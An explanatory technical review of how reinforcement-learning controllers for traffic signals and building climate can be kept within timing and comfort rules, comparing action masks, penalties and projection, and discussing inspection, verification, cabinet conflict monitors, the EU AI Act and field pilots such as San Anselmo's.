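All the tests used traffic between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. According to the paper, most greens below this range last only the required minimum, which leaves little to optimise. Well above capacity, most greens run to their maximum, so learned and actuated control both behave much like a fixed timetable. The benefit of learning therefore depends on how much choice the rules leave the controller.

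Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, combined a mask that enforces the timing rules with a network that displays how strongly each phase affects each approach to the junction. They report lower delays than their baselines in simulation. The display can help engineers understand a decision.

### What comfort costs in a building

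*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a fixed penalty, an adjusted penalty and projection for controlling buildings. It uses the simulator from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one program has to control the heating, ventilation and cooling of unfamiliar buildings. Each zone has a comfort band, the temperature range it should stay within. The competition's score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better. Comfort loss measures the productivity that occupants lose when a zone leaves its band.

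Since the comfort band is a state rule, restricting commands requires a model. Chen and colleagues predict a zone's temperature five minutes ahead as

$$T' = \frac{T + d + \beta\,(G\,T_s + H)}{1 + \beta G}$$

Here $T$ is the current temperature, $d$ the drift caused by weather, sunshine and occupants, $G$ the airflow, $T_s$ the temperature of the supplied air and $H$ the heat from a hot-water coil. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the zone responds. The program estimates $d$ and $\beta$ while the building operates.

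Suppose $T + d$ is 20.5 degrees, the supplied air is at 20 degrees, $\beta$ is 0.002 degrees per watt and $G$ is 100 watts per degree. To reach a comfort minimum of 21 degrees, the coil must deliver at least 350 watts. With half the airflow, 300 watts would be enough. At a given air temperature, each comfort limit is a straight line on a graph of airflow against heat, so the permitted commands form a polygon, and a safety layer can project forbidden commands onto it.

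Chen and colleagues first examined penalties without any learning. A program used the model to find the cheapest command for the next five minutes, with comfort either as a hard limit or as a penalty. The table gives the scores in thousandths:

| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
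| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A large enough penalty gives the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of finite penalties predicts. The necessary penalty weight depends on the shadow price, which is the extra energy and carbon cost of meeting the requirement slightly more closely. When the weight fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios, comfort loss rose by about 0.00147 and the weighted energy and carbon cost fell by 0.00022. Avoiding one unit of comfort loss therefore added about 0.15 to the weighted cost. The competition values that unit at 0.6, roughly four times as much, so meeting the requirement is worthwhile.

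The shadow price varies between buildings. A penalty weight of 10,000 performed best on the training scenarios but was 3.9% worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings. The loss was concentrated in a few buildings and averaged 11.6% in Phoenix. A weight of 100,000 avoided this loss only because it reproduced the hard limit.

The ranking reverses when comfort is worth less than it costs to provide. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with lower values for comfort and found that a suitable penalty did better than the hard limit once the value fell below about 0.15. The penalty's advantage was 1.8% at a value of 0.06 and 28% at 0.006. A penalty is the better choice in these cases because leaving the comfort band can be worthwhile under this scoring.

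### Three ways to train for comfort

Chen and colleagues then used proximal policy optimization to train networks that set each zone's airflow and heat. All versions had the same type of network and received the same model predictions. The fixed penalty used the competition's weight for comfort. The adjusted penalty started at that weight and grew whenever average comfort loss exceeded a threshold. The projection used the competition's reward, and it corrected any command that the model predicted would take a zone outside its band.

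The controllers were tested on four combinations of building and climate that were kept out of training. Each cell in this table gives the weighted comfort loss, then the weighted cost of energy and carbon, both in thousandths per step. The two add up to the total score.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 + 70.4 | 21.3 + 71.9 | 0.14 + 61.3 |
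| 400,000 | 5.7 + 44.2 | 2.2 + 44.4 | 0.10 + 43.6 |
| 1,200,000 | 10.1 + 38.6 | 0.6 + 37.2 | 0.12 + 39.9 |
| 3,000,000 | 21.2 + 25.9 | 1.6 + 26.4 | 0.13 + 57.1 |

At the first test, comfort loss was already about 150 times smaller with projection than with either penalty. Some loss remained because the model is only approximate and the projection layer let the original command through when no permitted command existed. This projection therefore doesn't provide a hard guarantee.

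After 400,000 steps, the total scores were close and the ranges across three random seeds overlapped. Longer training changed the ranking, and the adjusted penalty reached the best total, 28.0, although its comfort loss was still about 12 times that of projection. Projection kept comfort the same, but its energy and carbon cost rose by more than 40%.

With the fixed penalty, the controller never learned to meet the requirement reliably. After 3 million steps, its energy and carbon cost was about the same as with the adjusted penalty, but its comfort loss was 13 times as large. Its total score of 47.1 was still better than projection's 57.2, so comparing only total scores would hide a comfort loss about 160 times projection's.

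The fixed weight was about four times the shadow price, so in theory it was large enough. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak. All zones share one reward, so a violation in one zone has little effect on it. The adjusted penalty amplified that effect as its weight grew to between 50 and 61 times the starting value. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed weight of that size, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of adjusting the weight from the benefit of a larger one.

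The adjusted weight also kept rising and never settled, because comfort loss in training fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. Chen and colleagues note that the results depend on the threshold and the step size of the adjustment.

It is not yet clear why the projected controller got worse. One possible cause is that training credited the controller's own command with the effects of the corrected one, which can lead to action aliasing. A penalty for each correction might help, as it did in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, but this experiment didn't include one.

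Only two runs per method continued beyond 400,000 steps, and all the results come from one simulator. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the methods ranked in the same order as in the table at 1.2 million steps. The adjusted penalty scored 0.035, projection 0.050 and the fixed penalty 0.059, where lower is better. The program that used the model with a hard limit and no learned policy scored 0.012, about a third of the best learned controller's score.

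Chen and colleagues conclude that a hard limit is better when meeting the requirement is worth more than it costs and a model can translate the requirement into limits on commands. They recommend a penalty when the requirement is worth less than its cost, and consider it the only option when no such model exists. A penalty also works better when the requirement is temporarily impossible to meet, for example while a cold building warms up in the morning. A hard limit then needs a fallback rule, and theirs minimizes the violation first and cost second.

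### Three switch-offs a day

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* includes a simulated company that must keep its electrical load below 1.24, on the study's own scale, for a whole day. For each 15-minute period, the controller either leaves the air conditioning on or switches it off. The law permits at most three switch-offs a day. The controller's inputs are the last period's consumption, a forecast for the next period and the number of switch-offs left. At the end of the day, it receives a reward of 1 if the load always stayed below the limit, and −1 otherwise.

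The legal cap is a command rule that forbids "off" when no switch-offs are left. The study's mask adds a separate heuristic that permits "off" only if the forecast load is above a threshold. This prevents switch-offs at times of low demand, which would be legal but wasteful.

The researchers trained a controller for a million steps at each threshold and level of forecast error, then tested it on 100 days. The table gives the share of days on which the load stayed below the limit:

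| Standard deviation of forecast error | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

A controller without the heuristic never succeeded, even with perfect forecasts, probably because it used its switch-offs too early. If an untrained controller chooses "off" half the time, it uses the last of its three switch-offs after an average of six periods, at 1:30 in the morning. The chance that any are left at 10:00 is less than one in a billion, and a million steps cover only about 10,400 days. If the peak comes after that, the controller fails and earns −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Penalised controllers had the same difficulty on the larger maps of µRTS.

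As the mask tightened, it also determined more of the controller's behavior. At a threshold of 1.20, a simple rule of switching off whenever the mask allows it would be close to a sensible strategy. The study doesn't compare the controllers with such a rule, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

The researchers conclude that masking can be necessary when the controller can use an action only a few times. Their results show that the controller needed some guidance in this setup, but they did not test a penalty. A small penalty for each switch-off might also have taught the controller to save switch-offs for later.

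When forecasts are poor, a tight threshold can block switch-offs that the company needs. If the true load will be 1.25, just above the limit, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the forecast will be below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask will then forbid a switch-off. The tightest mask still did at least as well as the others at every level of error tested, so within that range, saving switch-offs mattered more than the needed ones it blocked.

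### When a heuristic is wrong

In another part of *Integrating Human Knowledge*, a heuristic mask made performance worse. The controller ordered stock for a simulated warehouse, and two masks kept its orders near or above the quantity that a standard formula recommends. The formula approaches the best strategy as lost sales become very expensive compared with storage.

When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, both masks helped. With random delivery times, the better one lowered the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93. When the two costs were equal, the formula was less suitable, and the masks raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79, or by 9% and 16%, because they had removed the better orders from the controller's choices. A designer could detect such a loss by training a second controller without these masks, while keeping any legal or safety limits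 in place.

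## How compliance can be shown to a regulator

Researchers who compare controllers count violations in their own simulators, using traffic they chose. A regulator has to judge a controller that someone else built and that will operate in traffic nobody simulated. How hard this is depends largely on whether a restriction or a penalty enforces the rule.

### Five conditions for trusting a restriction

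The argument for a restriction is short. The equipment can't break the rule, because forbidden commands never reach it. This follows if five conditions hold:

1. The restriction states the rule correctly.
2. Every command to the equipment passes through the restriction.
3. The information that the restriction uses is true.
4. At least one permitted command always remains.
5. The version in the field is the one that the inspector examined.

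An inspector can check all five without analysing the neural network or knowing its reward.

Stating a rule correctly takes care because it can have exceptions. Under the US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for road signs and signals, red must follow a steady circular yellow. But Roundabout Technologies' *Part 4F Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, an unofficial online copy of the chapter, includes an exception. When preemption begins, for example for a fire engine, the signal may go from yellow back to the green it had before. A programmer who overlooks the exception writes a mask that forbids a permitted change, while one who applies it too widely lets the signal return from yellow to green at any time. A test based on the programmer's own reading of the manual would miss either error, so a second engineer should write the list of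 permitted changes independently.

Many of the mask's numbers aren't in the manual. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal controllers on streets, notes that the manual leaves yellow and red clearance times to engineering judgement and that individual states may add requirements. An inspector therefore has to compare the mask's numbers with the timing plan for that junction. If pedestrians there need 18 seconds to cross, a mask with a 10-second minimum is wrong even if it passes every software test.

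The second condition fails if a command can bypass the restriction. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) simulates nine junctions modelled on central Athens, where a fixed rule inserts 5 seconds of yellow and all red at every change of phase. The network does not output this interval itself, so a city that installed the network without the rule would get no clearance time. On a real street, remote operators, maintenance staff and emergency-vehicle equipment may also send commands. The restriction should therefore be as close to the lamps as possible.

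An inspector can confirm the inputs to some rules more easily than others. A minimum green rule needs only a clock and the current phase. Chen, Fang and Sadeh describe a design that blocks the controller from acting while a detector registers pedestrians on a crossing. If the detector misses someone, the restriction permits a signal change that it should have blocked.

Engineers can confirm the version by computing a digital fingerprint of the mask program and its table of times, then later comparing it with the fingerprint of the software in the cabinet. The fingerprint doesn't have to include the network, so the network's designer could retrain it every night without a new inspection, as long as its commands still passed through the same mask.

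Like a restricted controller, a penalised one needs a correctly stated rule, accurate inputs and an unchanged version. But its actions are not restricted, so it relies on the network having learned the rule well enough for every situation it will meet. An inspector cannot confirm this from the penalty weight.

### Checking every case at the two-phase junction

The mask at the two-phase junction covers 26 combinations of phase and elapsed green. With two commands in each, it has 52 answers. A test program can go through all of them:

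- It compares each answer with the rule, and should find 6 forbidden commands and 46 permitted ones.
- It confirms that every combination leaves at least one permitted command.
- It follows each permitted command to its result. "Keep" adds 5 seconds and never takes the green past 60, while "change" leads through the clearance interval to the other phase at 0 seconds. Both lead to another of the 26 combinations.

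The calculation proves that if the junction starts in one of the 26, it will obey both green-time limits as long as the five conditions hold. The calculation doesn't involve the network or the queues, so the result holds for any policy in any traffic.

The inspector should also test inputs that ought never to occur. When a clock fails, the mask program may receive the value "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with this value is false. The tests $g \ge 10$ and $g + 5 \le 60$ would then both fail, and the mask would forbid both commands. Many programs would then pick one at random. A designer can prevent this by adding a test that switches the junction to a fixed timing plan whenever the clock reading is invalid.

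Larger junctions have longer tables, but a computer can still check them. For example, a ring-and-barrier controller with eight compatible pairs of movements, and a clock for each ring that counts from 0 to 60 seconds, has 8 × 61 × 61 = 29,768 combinations. With eight possible next pairs, that makes 238,144 answers, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. For a state rule, such as a tank's minimum level, the inspector must also examine the safe set and the equipment model used to compute it.

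### A network that only sets limits

A designer can also make inspection easier by giving the network less to control. *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes this for German signals, many of which use time-gap control. Under this method, engineers set an earliest and a latest time for each phase change. After the earliest time, the local controller changes phase if the detectors register no vehicles for a set period. At the latest time, it changes phase even if vehicles are still arriving.

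In the proposed design, the network chooses only these two times, at most once per cycle, and the local controller continues to decide when the lights change. For each change of phase, the network computes two numbers between 0 and 1, $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$. The program converts them as follows:

$$T_{\max} = L + \text{round}\big(u_{\max}(U-L)\big), \qquad T_{\min} = L + \text{round}\big(u_{\min}(T_{\max}-L)\big)$$

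Here $L$ and $U$ are the earliest and latest times that the engineers allow. If these are 10 and 60 seconds, outputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give a latest time of 35 seconds and an earliest time of 15. An inspector can confirm from the formulas alone that, whatever the network computes, the earliest time can't be below $L$, the latest can't be above $U$, and the earliest can't be later than the latest.

The safety rules stay in the local controller, where they already were. In the first simulations, this design improved traffic flow by more than 20% on average over the existing control programme. But under this design the network can't change the order of the phases, or respond to a sudden queue before the next cycle.

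### Testing a controller trained with penalties

With penalties alone, the simplest evidence is a long test without violations. Suppose that the controller breaks a rule with probability $p$ at each decision, independently of the other decisions. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ decisions is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough decisions to bring this down to 5%:

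$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that the violation rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million decisions without a violation. At one decision every 5 seconds, the test takes about 173 days. A single violation during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million decisions, or about 275 days.

A limit of one violation per million decisions isn't strict either. At that rate, a junction that makes 17,280 decisions a day would break the rule about once every 58 days, and a city with 500 such junctions would see eight or nine violations a day.

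A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time would cut the wait from 173 days to just over four hours. The tester can also examine the network's probabilities instead of waiting for a violation. If a controller draws its commands at random and gives "change" a probability of 0.7% at 5 seconds of green, the tester can see the problem at the first such decision.

Both shortcuts still assume that the test resembles the street. Decisions 5 seconds apart involve nearly the same queues, so 3 million of them provide less evidence than 3 million independent ones. Violations can also cluster in busy periods. With a penalty weight of 50, the best policy at the two-phase junction ends greens early only when more than ten cars are waiting. If queues get that long for two hours a day, only about 250,000 of the 3 million decisions test the policy when it might break the rule. Even if those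 decisions were independent and free of violations, they would show only that the violation rate in busy periods is below 12 in a million.

Some simulations leave out the people a rule protects. Chen, Fang and Sadeh cite a survey of 160 papers on learned signal control, only one of which accounted for pedestrians. A test without pedestrians can't show what a controller does when someone is still on the crossing. Test results also have to be collected again whenever the designer retrains the network.

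### Looking inside the network

An inspector can also examine a penalised controller by formal verification, which proves a statement about the network for all inputs in a given range. At the two-phase junction, the inspector could do this by checking inputs one by one. If each road holds up to 30 cars, the network has 26 × 31 × 31 = 24,986 possible inputs, and in 5,766 of them the rule forbids one of the commands. Running the network on all 5,766 would show whether it ever gives the forbidden command the higher score. If it never does, and the controller always takes the command with the highest score, that version obeys the rule as reliably as a masked one, provided its inputs are correct.

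Checking every combination of queues becomes impractical as junctions grow. A junction with twelve lanes of up to 30 cars each has about $8 \times 10^{17}$ combinations. A computer that checked a million per second would need some 25,000 years.

Verification software calculates limits on the scores for whole ranges of inputs. Suppose that, at 5 seconds of green in phase A, the score for "change" minus the score for "keep" equals $0.1(q_B - q_A) - 4$, where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the queues on the two roads, each from 0 to 30. The difference is largest, at −1, when $q_B$ is 30 and $q_A$ is 0. This one calculation proves that "keep" scores higher in all 961 combinations. A real neural network has no single linear formula, so the software has to split the range into many pieces or use looser limits, which may not prove which action scores higher.

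*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance in this way. Each network had 300 hidden units, and later tools can handle larger ones. If the software finds a violation, it reports the input that causes it, but the designer then has to retrain the network and verify it again. A mask needs no new proof after retraining. Verification also can't give a hard guarantee for a controller that draws commands from a softmax, since every command keeps some chance of being chosen.

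An inspector might instead want a policy that people can read. Chen, Fang and Sadeh describe work that used the VIPER algorithm to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a signal controller's network. VIPER concentrates on the states where a poor choice loses the most future reward. For the two-phase junction, the tree might begin with "Has the green lasted at least 10 seconds?" and output "keep" if it hasn't. If no question includes the 60-second limit, an engineer can see at once that the maximum green is missing.

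A proof about the decision tree applies to the street only if the tree runs there in place of the network. If the tree only explains the network and the two agree on 99.9% of decisions, they still differ about 17 times a day, and those could be the decisions that break the rule. Installing the tree avoids this problem but may reduce performance. The display that Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues built in 2026 has the same limitation as an explanatory tree. In their design, compliance comes from the mask.

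Monitoring a controller in use requires fewer assumptions about the network. A separate program records every command and checks it against the rules, so a regulator can count the actual violations. But the program records a violation only after it has happened. If the monitor can block a command before it takes effect, it is a safety layer, and any guarantee comes from that layer. The override on Ceton's penalised signal controllers was such a layer.

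### What signal standards regulate

Traffic engineering had rules for automatic equipment long before anyone proposed training it. FHWA (2023) adopted the 11th Edition of the US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices in a federal rule that took effect on January 18, 2024. The manual governs what road users see, such as the order of the lights, and recommends that a yellow last between 3 and 6 seconds. Chen, Fang and Sadeh point out that many of its standards concern individual signals, which a controller does not set if it chooses among predefined phases.

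State agencies issue more detailed guidance. For example, the guidance from Colorado's transport department, CDOT, on timing the yellow and red clearance covers minimum and maximum values, rounding and on-site measurements. Chen, Fang and Sadeh cite a review of signal-timing policies in 15 states that found recommendations on minimum greens, clearance and when to serve turning traffic. They want designers to build such recommendations into the action space, but warn that some of the values are arbitrary.

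The German guideline for traffic signals is the RiLSA, which a road and transport research association, the FGSV, publishes. It calculates the time between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one as

$$t_z = t_{\ddot u} + t_r - t_e$$

Here $t_{\ddot u}$ is how long after the end of green vehicles may still cross the stop line, $t_r$ is the time the last of them needs to clear the conflict area, and $t_e$ is the time the first vehicle from the other direction needs to reach it. For example, the last car might cross the line 3 seconds after green ends and need 2.6 seconds to travel 26 metres at 10 metres a second. If the first car from the side street reaches the conflict area 0.9 seconds after its light turns green, the interval must be at least 3 + 2.6 − 0.9 = 4.7 seconds, which engineers would round up to 5.

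Repeating this for each pair of conflicting movements produces a table. A mask can use the table directly, and an inspector can recalculate every entry from distances and speeds. A designer could instead add the same rule to the reward as a penalty for each missing second, but the table would then describe only what the designer wanted the network to learn.

### The monitor in the signal cabinet

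Signal cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, that doesn't rely on the controller. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), every junction has one, and if it detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash. The US manual requires both this monitor and an independent flasher, according to Roundabout Technologies' *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*.

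The monitor is the closest existing equivalent to a safety layer, but it checks only some of the rules. The table combines the conflict check with functions listed in a data sheet from Econolite (2021), a maker of signal equipment, and in the user manuals for EDI and Rae monitors.

| Rule or fault | Does the monitor check it? |
|---|---|
| Conflicting movements must not have green together | Yes |
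| One signal must not show two colours at once | Yes |
| A signal must not go dark when it should be red | Yes |
| Yellow must not be missing or too short | Yes, unless someone has disabled the check |
| The time between one green and the next must not be too short | Yes |
| Supply voltage must not fall too low | Yes |
| Green must last for its minimum time | No |
| Green must end by its maximum time | No |
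| Phases must follow a comfortable order | No |
| Pedestrians must not wait too long | No |

At the two-phase junction, the monitor would detect a controller that gave both roads green or skipped the clearance interval. If the controller ended every green after 5 seconds and then showed a correct yellow and all red, the monitor would not detect a fault. A mask or a local controller therefore has to enforce the minimum green, and its developers can't rely on the monitor to catch their mistakes. The monitor also doesn't detect when a controller obeys every rule but makes pedestrians wait longer, as one of the designs at Lemgo did.

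The inspected version of a monitor should include its settings. The EDI manual lists an option that disables the minimum-yellow check, so a junction could have an approved monitor that doesn't perform one of the checks the city bought it for.

Another difference is that the monitor responds to conflicting greens by putting the junction into flash, while a mask removes the request and traffic keeps moving. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so drivers have to take turns. In Florida, pedestrians get no signal, because FDOT's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2009) requires pedestrian signals to stay dark while a junction is flashing. Flashing is a sensible response to a rare hardware fault, but a network that requested conflicting greens once in a million decisions would trigger it about every two months.

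Two features of the monitor would be useful in a learned controller. It measures the electrical signals to the lamps, so it can catch an unsafe display whichever program caused it. According to Econolite, the cabinet also goes into flash if the monitor's programming permits more than the controller's does. Automatically comparing two separate sets of rules in this way can reveal a mistake in one of them before any driver encounters it.

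### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. Its list in Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A recital gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

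Whether a learned controller counts as high-risk depends on what harm its failure can cause. If a network sets signal phases directly and no other component prevents conflicting greens, its failure endangers people. If the network only chooses among permitted phases, its worst mistakes cause queues, and the designer could argue that it has no safety function. The mask has a safety function, but a fixed table that people wrote may not count as AI under the Act. Restricting the network's actions might therefore take it out of the high-risk category. The Act doesn't settle this point, and a regulator could reply that long queues also endanger people, for example by delaying ambulances. The temperature controller of a single office building probably falls outside this part of Annex III, which concerns the supply of heating.

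For high-risk systems, the Act imposes several duties that bear on operational rules:

- Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then control those that remain.
- They must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance.
- The system must log events automatically, and people must be able to oversee and stop it.
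- It must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.

A signal controller with a mask, a fixed plan for clock failures and a cabinet monitor fits this description well. A penalised controller could also comply if its provider set a threshold for violations and tested the controller against it. The Act mentions probabilistic thresholds, which suggests that it doesn't always require a hard guarantee.

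Providers of infrastructure systems assess conformity themselves, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the original assessment. A provider who retrains a network behind an unchanged action mask can describe in advance what may change and what may not. The effect of retraining on compliance is harder to predict when the controller relies on penalties.

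These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws, such as machinery, has until August 2, 2028.

### No official preference for restrictions

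No provision in the US manual, the RiLSA or the AI Act directs designers to use restrictions instead of penalties. The signal standards cover what the lamps show, regardless of how the controller made its decision. The AI Act's duties don't depend on the training method.

These texts still favour restrictions indirectly. The US manual requires an independent device that can override the controller, so a reliable controller is not enough by itself. The AI Act puts safe design ahead of measures that control the remaining risk. But the explicit advice to enforce timing rules through the action space comes from researchers such as Chen, Fang and Sadeh. They also expect constrained optimisation to provide firmer guarantees than most learned signal controllers had in 2022.

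### What field pilots reveal

In 2022, Chen, Fang and Sadeh knew of no learned signal controller in use on a street. Fang and Sadeh, who worked with Econolite on the research reported in *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, write there that policies for several cooperating learned controllers are not widely deployed. The more recent studies still use simulators. In a simulation of one junction, Alsaqabi reports 46.3% less delay than a fixed timing plan and 34.4% less than actuated control, and considers the controller suitable for real deployment because it works within realistic timing limits. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* says that several challenges remain before learned controllers are ready for the field.

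The best-documented recent pilot of AI at a traffic signal is at the Hub, the busiest junction in Marin County, California. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes the controller, which began operating in August 2025. Cameras track cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians. The system then simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and selects the most effective timing from a set of "allowable signal plans".

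San Anselmo's signal system probably doesn't use reinforcement learning to choose its timing. Its maker writes in Y Combinator's *Roundabout Technologies* that the system simulates all possible signal states and picks the one with the lowest waiting times. This is planning by simulation, which runs a new search for each decision instead of using a policy learned in advance. Neither description mentions reinforcement learning, but both are too brief to rule it out in some part of the system. The system is adaptive under the definition in FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, which covers signal systems that adjust some or all of their timing to traffic in real time.

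The phrase "allowable signal plans" suggests an action restriction, since the system can select only from a list. A restriction works the same way whether a search or a trained network makes the choice, so the pilot could still offer useful lessons for learned controllers. However, the published accounts don't explain who wrote the list, which rules it covers or what happens if no plan is allowable. They give no count of rejected commands or violations.

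Pradhan, the company's co-founder, says in the 2026 presentation *Why Traffic Signals Need Richer Detection Inputs* that the system is live in three Bay Area jurisdictions. The presentation lists several safety functions, including a longer red clearance for cyclists still in the junction. Extending a clearance interval makes the rule stricter, so detecting a cyclist who isn't there only causes delay. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the ordinary clearance still applies, provided another component enforces it.

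The public results are about traffic flow. The Department of Transportation reports that the system reduced time spent at the Hub by about 30% and saved drivers a combined 91 hours. Local officials say it saves more than 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which is about 5 seconds per vehicle. In Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, the town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating its traffic study to get a fair comparison. The town has a $250,000 grant to extend the system to all 12 of its signals.

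A planned adaptive signal in Tiburon, California, shows how a public authority can set limits before installation. According to Martinez, in *Adaptive signal pilot at Trestle Glen won't come until spring*, the town's consultant must first analyse the junction and agree with Caltrans, the state transport agency, on what the state will allow. The town council will decide whether to invite bids only after that, and the town doesn't expect the signal to operate before spring 2027.
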